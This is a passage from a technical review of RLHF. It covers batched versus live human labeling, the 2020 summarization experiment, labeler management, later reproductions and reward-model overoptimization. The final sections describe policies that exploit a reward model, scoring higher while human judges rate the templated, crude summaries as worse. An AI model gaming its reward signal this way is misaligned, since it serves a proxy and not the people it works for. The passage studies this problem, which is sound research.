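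The precedent offers only limited support for batches. The bots chose from a list of possible answers, and the teacher's feedback trained them directly. There was no reward model that could become inaccurate as the bot changed, and that risk was the reason for live labeling. Li and colleagues also collected feedback from real people on 10,000 answers, but in a single round. They chose batches for that experiment because live learning would have required keeping many copies of the bot synchronized while each talked to a different person.

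Stiennon and colleagues adopted batches in 2020, and supervised their labelers more closely at the same time.

### Repeated rounds at other laboratories

Other developers have mostly followed the batched plan, though many of them call it "online". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a roughly weekly cycle at Anthropic. Workers talked to the latest models and chose the better of two replies at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the earlier ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and gave the workers the new policies to talk to. They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional, because each round produced a new model instead of updating the old one.

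Their reason was a more specific version of the 2019 one. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples, and a policy trained to earn high scores produces examples in that range. The final reward model agreed with workers' choices 74% of the time on data from early models, but only 67% of the time on data from the models trained by reinforcement learning, because the better replies were harder to tell apart.

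The weekly policies clearly beat an earlier one trained on a fixed dataset, but they also had about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two policies of 52 billion parameters. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies, and the other from the same number divided equally among early models, best-of-N samples and policies from the weekly rounds. All other settings were identical, and workers clearly preferred the second policy.

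This is better evidence for fresh labels than the 2019 comparison, because the workers' preference held at several points during training. But it comes from only one pair of runs. It does not show how much the weekly policies' replies contributed compared with the best-of-N samples, or whether live labeling would have done even better.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so a new batch from one policy may cover only a narrow range of replies. Anthropic partly avoided this by having workers talk to several versions of the model at once.

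Meta did something similar at a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches while it trained five successive versions of its chat model. Before a new round of training, labelers judged replies from the latest version so that the reward model would stay accurate on them. In the vision work described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made weekly updates to the set of models that produced the replies. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide for open-source developers, says the Claude and Llama 2 projects showed that repeated rounds significantly improve a model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and slow.

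*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of its social chatbots, shows how quickly a reward model can go out of date. The table gives the accuracy of four reward models on four batches of human comparisons from late 2024, where guessing would score 50%. Each model trained on all the labels up to the date in its row:

| Last labels used | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
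|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on batches collected after its training. When annotators chatted with the bots live instead of judging stored conversations, the September model's accuracy fell from 61% to about 50% on later batches, no better than guessing. Adding new labels restored the accuracy without reducing it on older batches, which supports the 2019 plan to keep every label. The users, topics and product features changed between batches along with the chatbots, so the drop overstates the effect of the policy's own drift.

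### Fresh outputs and fresh labels are different things

PPO always trains a policy on its own new outputs, scored by a reward model, even if the human labels used to train the reward model are old. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common alternative, has no reward model and can train the policy without new outputs, using pairs of outputs that somebody has already compared.

| Method | Outputs the policy learns from | Source of the judgments |
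|---|---|---|
| PPO with advance labels | Its own, current | Reward model trained on human labels of the starting model |
| PPO with live or batched labels | Its own, current | Reward model trained on human labels that include recent policies |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Other or older models' | The human labels in the dataset |
| Repeated DPO with an AI judge | Its own, renewed each round | An AI judge |

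The 2019 comparison isolated the effect of fresh labels, since both policies learned from their own current outputs. Many later comparisons of "online" and "offline" training change both whether the labels are fresh and whether the policy learns from its own current outputs, so an advantage for online training does not show that fresh human labels are worth their cost.

In early rounds of Llama 2, Meta trained each version only on the best replies sampled from the previous one. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best replies from all the earlier versions and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures.

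The other case is a test with real users in *CharacterFlywheel*. Meta trained two copies of the same chatbot with reinforcement learning, one on users' conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier models. The first scored 10.6% higher on a measure of how much people used it and 1.6% higher on a measure of how many people used it. Both copies wrote their own new replies during training, so the test shows the value of recent conversations, not of recent labels.

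The clearest recent test of fresh labels comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices between two responses. Their four methods include close equivalents of advance, batched and live labeling:

| Method | Responses shown to the labeler | Updates to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
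| Offline | From the starting model | Trained once, then frozen |
| Periodic | From the latest version, renewed every 25,600 choices | Retrained on all choices each time |
| Online | From the current policy | Adjusted after every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The most informative pair among 16 from the current policy | Adjusted after every 64 choices |

The other three methods all did much better than the offline one. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. The policy trained on its own current responses even in the offline method, so the gap between the offline and online methods mostly reflects the online method's fresh labels.

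That tenfold saving also depends on choosing informative pairs of responses to compare. The reward model contains 100 small networks, and the method selects the pair for which their predictions of the better response differ most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it would be useless to compare "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." but informative to compare "positive" with "Neutral." Christiano and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this method in 2017 and found that it made results worse on some tasks.

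Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in labeling at a million choices, but they get this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond their data. They found that earlier online methods eventually collapsed during training, and they prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

In all these experiments, the labels came from a larger reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback. It gave labels immediately and by the same standard throughout. The results therefore support the 2019 team's reason for wanting live labels but do not test its reasons for giving them up. With real people, adjusting the model after every 64 choices would bring back the waiting and the quality checks that had caused the team trouble.

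### Labels from AI judges and users

If an AI system provides the judgments in actual training as well as in experiments, fresh labels become cheap. *Anyprefer* (2025) describes a loop in which a judge model helps turn the current model's outputs into new preference data. DPO then trains the model on that data, and the next round starts from the improved model. This removes the delay that made live labeling difficult, but the quality of the labels is limited by the quality of the judge.

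*Spread Preference Annotation* (2024) does without a separate judge. In each round, the latest model $\pi$ writes two responses to a new prompt and then judges them by comparing its own probabilities with those of the initial model $\rho$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ is better}) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\rho(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\rho(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

This follows from the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty, because the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards. If training has doubled the probability of $y_1$ and halved that of $y_2$, then $y_1$ gets the label "better", whatever the value of $\beta$.

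Such a label adds no new human judgment. It applies the preferences learned in earlier training to new prompts. If the early labels had rewarded copying, as they did in 2019, this procedure alone would probably continue to reward it.

Users of a finished product can also provide human judgments at almost no cost. But in *CharacterFlywheel*, predictions of users' reactions had failed as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users supplied a constant stream of new conversations, while trained annotators still made the comparisons that mattered most for the reward.

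## The 2020 summarization experiment with batched labels

Stiennon and colleagues followed the advice to label in batches, but they also changed almost every other part of the summarization experiment. Their labelers preferred the new models' summaries to human-written ones, the models did not simply copy, and researchers now agreed with labelers about as often as with other researchers. Because so much changed at once, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from batching.

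### What the team rebuilt

The new models used the same design as GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and came in two main sizes, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The larger was almost nine times the size of the 2019 model.

The team also cleaned the TL;DR dataset of about 3 million Reddit posts. They removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. That left 287,790 posts. They then kept only those whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly so that length would affect the comparisons less. The final dataset has 123,169 posts, about two thirds of which concern relationships. The team used no news articles in fine-tuning and kept CNN/Daily Mail to test whether summarization skill would transfer to news.

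Training had three stages:

1. The pretrained model was the starting point for supervised fine-tuning on the Reddit authors' summaries. In 2019 the main policy had skipped this stage.
2. The reward model began as a copy of the supervised model and learned from choices between two summaries. The team trained each reward model with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out choices.
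3. The policy also began as a copy of the supervised model. PPO trained it on 1 million summaries, with β at 0.05. This stage used the larger set of 287,790 posts (minus the held-out ones), because it needs no human-written summaries.

By the end, the smaller policy had moved 18 nats from the supervised model and the larger one 14.

The team gave the value function its own network, separate from the policy's. In a comparison, policies trained this way got clearly higher reward than policies that shared a network with the value function. Separate networks use more memory, but they allow the value function to start as a copy of the reward model, which already predicts how a finished summary will score. The comparison measured only the reward model's scores, so it shows that PPO worked better with separate networks but not that people preferred the summaries.

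### Four generations of labels

The paper's diagram shows labeling and training as a regular cycle, but the appendix describes something less orderly. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to compare and "chose what seemed best at the time". They trained four generations of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. Adding up the appendix's counts gives these totals:

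| Reward model | Comparisons used | New comparisons | New ones that include a summary from an RL-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | 0 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | 2,599 |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 | 12,081 |

(The paper gives the total as 64,832 and does not explain the small difference.)

Nearly two thirds of the labels arrived before anyone had labeled a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The first such policy had moved only 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The team used the second reward model only for best-of-N, which samples several summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. It then trained three policies against the third reward model with different values of β, and they moved 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. The final policies started again from the supervised model, not from any of these three, and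 trained against the fourth reward model.

The case for live labeling was that a reward model needs to learn from outputs like those it will later score. The fourth reward model met this condition fairly well. About 9,600 of its comparisons included a summary from one of the two policies that had moved furthest from their starting point, and the final policies ended up at similar distances. A few large batches can therefore cover the relevant range if researchers deliberately train some policies to move about as far as the final ones will.

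### Managing the labelers

In 2019 the researchers had worked with labelers through Scale. For the new project, the team hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's post announcing the results. The contractors earned an hourly wage regardless of how many summaries they judged, which removed one incentive to hurry.

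Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, then wrote instructions for the rest. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of examples, where the website sometimes immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

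The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching its style. They gave no fixed rule for weighing one quality against another.

Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean. A summary can seem clear to someone who has just read the post and still confuse a reader who has not. In one comparison that Stiennon and colleagues released, a driver describes a collision at an intersection and asks whether an investigation could establish the other car's speed. A policy's summary includes the phrase "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", although the post says that the car slid 2 to 3 meters. In a note on this summary, the labeler asked whether driving fast had caused the accident. On the driver's own summary, the labeler wrote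 "Unclear what happened." After seeing the post, the labeler chose the driver's summary, giving a rating of 8 on a nine-point scale from certainty about one summary to certainty about the other.

This step should also make the 2019 shortcut harder to use, because labelers have to think about what a summary means before they can match it against the source text. The team did not test this.

Labelers could ask questions and discuss hard cases in a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each labeler answered came from a shared pool, so the team could compare answers and show labelers where they disagreed. The team dismissed the labelers who performed worst. The website had space for labelers to explain a choice or raise a concern about a question. Labelers in the 2019 run with the reversed reward had no such space.

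Labelers' standards can also shift over months of work. To detect this, OpenAI included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. Neither kind of summary changed much, so a change in how often labelers preferred one to the other would have meant that their standards had shifted. That rate stayed roughly constant.

### How well labelers and researchers agreed

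Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Both figures come from pairs of summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and exclude cases where someone had no preference. The team estimated that labelers and researchers agreed 73% of the time across all the training labels.

The 2019 paper gives the corresponding rate for Reddit summaries as 38% in one place and 46% in another. Chance agreement explains only part of the near doubling since then. Random answers agree 25% of the time with four options, as in 2019, and 50% with two, as in 2020.

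Take the earlier example of four outputs with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If two people choose independently with the probabilities that the formula gives (46%, 28%, 17% and 10%), they pick the same output 32% of the time. If the same two people judge the same outputs in pairs, the probabilities depend on the difference between scores:

| Difference in score | Number of pairs | How often the two people agree |
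|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 70% |

Average agreement rises from 32% to 58% because the question has changed, while the quality of judgment is exactly the same in both cases.

A fairer comparison sets labelers against researchers within each year, since both groups then face the same kind of question. The earlier model of careless labeling supposed that labelers apply the researchers' standard a fraction $s$ of the time and otherwise choose at random. With two options it becomes

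$$P(\text{researcher and labeler agree}) = 0.5 + s\,(A - 0.5)$$

where $A$ is how often researchers agree with each other. The 2020 figures give $s \approx 1.2$, which within the margins of error means that labelers matched the researchers' standard as well as another researcher would. The 2019 figures give about 0.36, or 0.58 if the higher rate is correct. By this measure the labelers really did come much closer to the researchers.

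Disagreement was still common. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest pairs and least skilled labelers to about 85% for the easiest pairs and most skilled labelers. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows one pair from the released data on which 22 people split evenly. When the team used the majority answer from three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per pair because it wanted to cover more pairs, even if the answers were less reliable.

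### Results on Reddit posts

In the main test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one written by the post's author. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries about 70% of the time.

These rates are lower than the 96% that the main 2019 policy achieved on Reddit posts, but they are better evidence of quality. The 2020 labelers often preferred the human-written summary, which the 2019 labelers had almost always rejected. The 2020 team had also removed very short summaries, which its reward model later scored lower on average.

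Labelers separately rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The policies beat the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. The larger policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

In one post in the appendix, a woman forgot to give one employer her schedule from another job, so she got no shifts that week. The supervised model incorrectly wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week". The larger policy wrote that she was not scheduled and included a question about how she could redeem herself. A labeler gave the supervised model's summary an overall score of 3 and the policy's a 5. The woman's own summary, which also mentions that her boss is intimidating, got a 6.

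### Correcting for length

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. Part of their advantage could therefore come from having more room. To estimate how much, the team fitted a formula to its comparisons that predicts the choice from the two summaries' sources and their lengths:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = q_A - q_B + c \log \frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

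Here $q$ is a source's quality apart from length, and $c$ measures how strongly labelers favor longer summaries. The last term is zero when the lengths are equal, so dropping it gives the win rate that the two sources would have at the same length.

With this correction, the larger policy's win rate fell from about 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The policy also beat the supervised model at every length the team examined, a result that does not depend on the correction formula.

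The 65% is an estimate, because the correction for length could err in either direction. A longer summary can be better because it contains more of what matters, so removing the whole effect of length may remove some real quality. The formula also applies the same length effect to every source. In the team's ratings of news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 1.28 points for one policy and only 0.14 for the human-written summaries, which suggests that the effect differs between sources.

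### News articles and the case for lead-3

Without any further training, the policies also summarized articles from CNN/Daily Mail. Labelers rated the results from 1 to 7:

| Summaries | Average length (characters) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
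| T5, an 11B Google model tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained on feedback about Reddit posts did nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. This is good evidence that it had learned something general about summaries and not only the habits of one forum. OpenAI also states that, after a correction for length, the policy's summaries rated above the human-written highlights. This is less certain because the policy's summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of 30, so few were close to the length of a typical set of highlights.

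The new policies copied much less than the 2019 ones, although the measures differ. The 2019 measure was a count of copied sentences, while Stiennon and colleagues calculated the share of a summary's pairs of adjacent words that also appear, in the same order, in the source. On Reddit posts this share was 61% for the larger pretrained model, 49% after supervised training and 46% after training on feedback. For the smaller model, feedback raised it slightly, from 49% to 53%. In 2019, by contrast, training on human choices made the main policy copy far more than the untuned model.

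Lead-3 still came first on news, as it had in 2019. This time the team examined 143 comparisons to find out why. In 20 of them, labelers had rated lead-3 at least 3 points above the human-written highlights. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point of the article. News sites write highlights for people who have already read the headline, but the dataset doesn't include headlines. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that was not in the article, so labelers could only treat it as made up.

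One article reports that a Dutch technology firm hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The highlights, which got a 3, say that the robots are made of old car parts and that an artist created them for a show, but don't mention the firm or the event. The article's first three sentences mention both and got a 7.

Length also explains part of the result, because lead-3 is about 50% longer than the highlights. Adjusting for length lowers its rating from 6.23 to 5.68, which is still slightly above the rating of the highlights. The labelers therefore had sound reasons for preferring copied sentences on this dataset, and a model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have been rated below lead-3.

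### The cost and the missing comparison

Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the labels took thousands of hours from labelers and considerable time from the researchers.

The same money could have paid labelers to write good summaries for a model to imitate, but the team said that comparing this approach with feedback was too expensive. The results therefore show that feedback from carefully managed labelers beats imitation of summaries written by Reddit users, but not that it beats imitation of carefully written ones. Better examples might well have produced a better supervised model, since the existing one got perfect scores about as often as the summaries it had learned to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues argued that feedback should have the advantage on tasks where good examples take a lot of skill or time to produce, which is plausible,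 but they didn't test it.

In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) raised a related objection. The labelers who judged the final summaries seemed to be the same people whose choices had trained the reward model, while the supervised models had never learned from those people. One would expect the labelers to prefer a model tuned to their own taste. During the final evaluation, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. This partly answers the objection, since it shows that the policies were not simply exploiting a taste that only the labelers had. But the researchers had trained the labelers, and people outside the project might have judged differently.

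### What caused the improvement

The two experiments differ in at least eight ways:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point of the main policy | Pretrained model | Supervised model |
| Reddit data | Little filtering | 123,169 filtered posts |
| Question to labelers | Best of four | Better of two |
| Number of labels | 60,000 | 64,832 |
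| Timing of labels | Live | Batched |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale | About 80 contractors managed by the researchers |
| Value function | Shared with the policy | Separate network |

An experiment that isolated batching would have changed only the timing. Nobody ran one, so its effect has to be inferred from other evidence.

The number of labels can hardly explain the difference, since it rose by only 8% and a choice between two summaries contains less information than a choice among four.

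Starting from a supervised model could by itself explain much of the reduction in copying. In 2019, with the same labelers and live labels, doing so had already removed most of the copying on Reddit posts, but it had not made the summaries accurate.

Increasing the reward model's size probably helped its accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes and found that doubling the size raised agreement with labelers by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. At that rate, going from 774 million to 6.7 billion parameters would add between 5 and 6 points, but going to 1.3 billion would add only a little over 1. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy already beat the human-written summaries, so a much larger model was not essential. These figures do not measure how much the policy also benefits from being larger.

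The best evidence that the labelers made a difference comes from comparisons that involved no trained model. In 2019, copied opening sentences nearly always beat the Reddit authors' summaries, but in 2020 they did poorly. Model size, starting point and network design affect neither kind of summary. Filtering had removed some bad human-written summaries, but that is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. The labelers, or the way the team trained them, must have changed what counted as a good summary.

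Batching helped make that supervision possible by giving the researchers time to review answers and talk to labelers between rounds. But removing bad labels before training did not bring the expected benefit. The reward model did not improve when the 2020 team left out the labelers who agreed with them least, and it got worse when they left out low-confidence answers. Training and dismissing labelers during the project may have mattered more than removing labels afterward, or the remaining errors may have been random enough to average out. A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the forum thread *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, likewise described batching mainly as a practical simplification.

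Nostalgebraist also questioned whether reinforcement learning was necessary. The experiment combined learning what people prefer with training a language model to maximize a score, and the results do not show how much each part contributed. The post suggested that labelers could instead mark the exact words that were wrong, such as "Canada" in "Paris, the capital of Canada", and that a model could learn directly from those marks. In the comments, one reader attributed the improvement to better labels and larger models. Another pointed out that the KL penalty could not explain it, because the 2019 experiment already had one.

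The appendix to the 2020 paper reports, without giving the data, that labelers judged best-of-N summaries and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when both had the same average score from the reward model. That suggests that most of the improvement came from having a good reward model, and that PPO was one of several ways to use it. PPO has a practical advantage, because best-of-N has to generate many summaries to produce each one it returns.

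In comments published by the conference, NeurIPS reviewers saw little technical novelty in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) but credited it with strong results and a useful dataset.

### An independent reproduction

OpenAI released its labels, code and 1.3-billion-parameter models. In 2024 Shengyi Huang and colleagues, at Hugging Face and other institutions, used the labels to repeat the training from scratch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes how they trained openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage.

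Larger models again did better. The reward models agreed with OpenAI's labelers on 63%, 67% and 69% of the held-out Reddit comparisons, from smallest to largest. The best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released policy. The policies also beat supervised models on summaries of similar length. Two of the smallest policies drifted too far from their supervised models and failed badly.

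OpenAI reported only one final policy of each size, but the reproduction used four seeds and showed that the result does not depend on a lucky run. Nor does the result depend on using the labelers who supplied the training data as judges, because the reproduction used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, instead. However, GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often and agreed with the smallest reward models on only about 40% of pairs, so the reproduction's 80% cannot be compared with OpenAI's 70%.

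Huang and colleagues reused OpenAI's labels, so they tested the training but not the label collection. Their success shows that another team can use the released labels to get similar results with different models. They also had to guess at some details. For example, they suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary that did not end within 48 tokens, as the 2019 code had done for badly formed outputs. That would explain how the policies learned to use nearly all the allowed length without going over it.

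### How researchers use the data now

In 2025 and 2026 the dataset has served mainly as a convenient test for new training methods, because the texts are short, small models can handle them, and many earlier results are available for comparison. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), for example, added a correction step to PPO and raised a Pythia model's win rate over its supervised version from 70% to 79%, as judged by GPT-4. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also used GPT-4 to compare a policy's summaries with those written by Reddit users. Models could already beat the Reddit summaries in 2020, so such tests can rank methods but are a poor measure of how good the best summaries now are.

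Some papers use the comparisons to study problems with labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reverses 20% to 40% of the choices at random to see which methods still work. The original labels were already noisy, since two labelers disagreed more than a quarter of the time. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the comparisons in experiments on generating artificial preference data that protects the privacy of the people behind the original data.

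*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses an AI model instead of human labelers to choose the better summary, and gives it almost the same definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage that the 2020 labelers received in their instructions.

The released dataset is larger than the total reported in the paper. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) both count about 93,000 pairs for training and 86,000 for validation. The validation set is large because the later batches were mostly for evaluating models. The training set includes 5,614 comparisons between summaries from the larger supervised model, which are missing from the paper's table. Repeated judgments of the same pairs may account for much of the remaining difference.

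*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that RLHF on the Reddit data lowered models' scores on an automatic test of factual consistency by 1.2 to 11.8 points. In the 2020 experiment, labelers had rated the policies trained with human feedback as more accurate than the supervised models. The two studies used different models and measures, so the newer result does not overturn the earlier one, but it suggests that training on overall preferences does not reliably make summaries more truthful.

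The other result concerns the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. When the two chatbots were versions of the same model, the log odds of a win were 1.37 times what the formula predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% would become 76%. This is probably because similar answers differ in only a few details, so people can more easily see which is better.

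In the 2020 data, about 41% of the comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, and the reward model treated them like all the others. If the same effect occurs in this data, the reward model was wrong about how much a given difference in score should mean for those pairs. Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the effect extends to reward models, because Arena scores whole models, while a reward model scores individual answers.

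## What happened when the reward model was optimized too far

A reward model learns from summaries that labelers have judged. PPO then trains the language model to write summaries that score highly, including kinds that no labeler has judged. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far this training could go before the scores became useless. The summaries improved at first and then became much worse, an effect that researchers call overoptimization.

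### Quality rose, then fell

For this test the team used an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, the third of four generations. They trained policies against it with different values of β, since a lower β lets a policy move further from the supervised model. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

The difference between two summaries' scores predicts how often labelers will prefer one to the other, so the team could plot predicted and actual preference rates on the same graph.

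Under light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more as the policies moved away from the supervised model. With more optimization, the reward model's predicted preference rate kept rising, but the actual rate fell behind it and then dropped. Eventually the reward model's scores became "anti-correlated with human preferences".

According to OpenAI's post on the experiment, summary quality peaked when the predicted reward reached about the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. Above that level, the reward model had almost no human-written examples to learn from.

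OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* says that on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a policy about 10 nats from its starting point before true quality began to fall. The final 2020 policies had moved 14 and 18 nats. However, they were trained against a newer reward model, which had learned from the summaries of policies that had already moved a long way, so quality probably began to fall at a greater distance. The team published no curve of quality against distance for the newer model, so a shorter run might have produced even better summaries.

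### What the most extreme policy wrote

The most extreme policy in the paper had moved 250 nats from the supervised model. Summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so it had moved at least 5 nats per token. On average, each token the policy generated was about 180 times as probable as under the supervised model. For a policy at 19 nats, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.5.

OpenAI's blog post shows how summaries of one Reddit post changed as optimization increased. The Reddit user, a 28-year-old man in San Jose, asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. A moderately optimized summary ends "Is it too late for me given I live in San Jose CA?" The most optimized one begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", though he had not postponed anything out of stubbornness. It continues with a complaint about harm to his fitness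 and ends with a crude plea for a change of "policy".

The paper prints eight summaries from this policy, and they all follow the same template. Each has three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", the word "dumbass" and the abbreviation "pls". These appear whether the summary is about a landlord who has not repaired a fridge or a roommate who keeps someone else's rent.

Stiennon and colleagues noted that these summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The 2019 policy trained without a penalty had written the same nonsense after every opening, but the 2020 policy adapted its template to each post's subject, probably because the reward model had learned to penalize summaries of the wrong post.

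### How β set the distance

Three of the policies trained against the third reward model appear in the paper's list of policies, with these values:

| β | Distance from the supervised model (nats) | Distance if it grew as 1/β² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 15.2 |

The last column comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that the scores of the supervised model's summaries follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The formula for the best policy under the penalty then gives

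$$\text{gain in average score} = \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{s^2}{2\beta^2}$$

If scores were normally distributed and PPO reached the exact optimum, halving β would double the gain in score and quadruple the distance. In practice the distance grew fivefold, which is fairly close given that neither assumption holds exactly.

Combining the two equations gives a gain in predicted reward of $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a policy has to quadruple its KL divergence to double the gain. This is why later researchers usually plot reward against the square root of the KL divergence.

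A small change in β can thus move a policy well past the point where quality peaks. The same β can also affect models differently: the two final policies were both trained with a β of 0.05 but reached different distances. The list of policies omits the one at 250 nats, so its β is unknown.

### Best-of-N

The team also optimized against reward models with best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N summaries from the supervised model. This amounts to a new policy, and its distance from the supervised model has a simple formula:

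$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula follows from ranking all possible summaries by score, where $u$ is a summary's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of N samples has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is the average of $\log N + (N-1)\log u$ for the best sample. The average of $\log u$ for that sample is $-1/N$, which gives the formula.

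For N = 8, log 8 is 2.08 and 7/8 is 0.88, so the distance is 1.2 nats. For N = 512, log 512 is 6.24 and 511/512 is almost 1, so the distance is 5.2 nats.

| N | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Best-of-N suits light optimization because the distance grows only with the logarithm of N. To move as far as the final PPO policies, best-of-N would need about 3 million samples per post to reach 14 nats and about 180 million to reach 18.

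Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper limit, which is not always the exact value. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, best-of-N can move it at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same output twice among its N samples. That is probably true of summaries with dozens of tokens, so the 2020 figures should be close.

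Beirami and colleagues also showed that, by the reward model's scores, best-of-N can beat a single fresh sample at most N/(N+1) of the time. If all N + 1 samples are equally likely to score highest, the fresh one does so with probability 1/(N+1). For N = 8 the limit is 89%, so a few samples are enough for most of the possible gain in win rate.

PPO moved further from the supervised model than best-of-N did to reach the same average reward and similar quality. Distances in nats are therefore not comparable between the two methods, and a limit that is safe for one may not be safe for the other.

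### ROUGE peaked earlier and lower

Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected the best one according to ROUGE or one of three reward models. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on how a measure ranks the summaries, so it can fairly compare measures that use different scales. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

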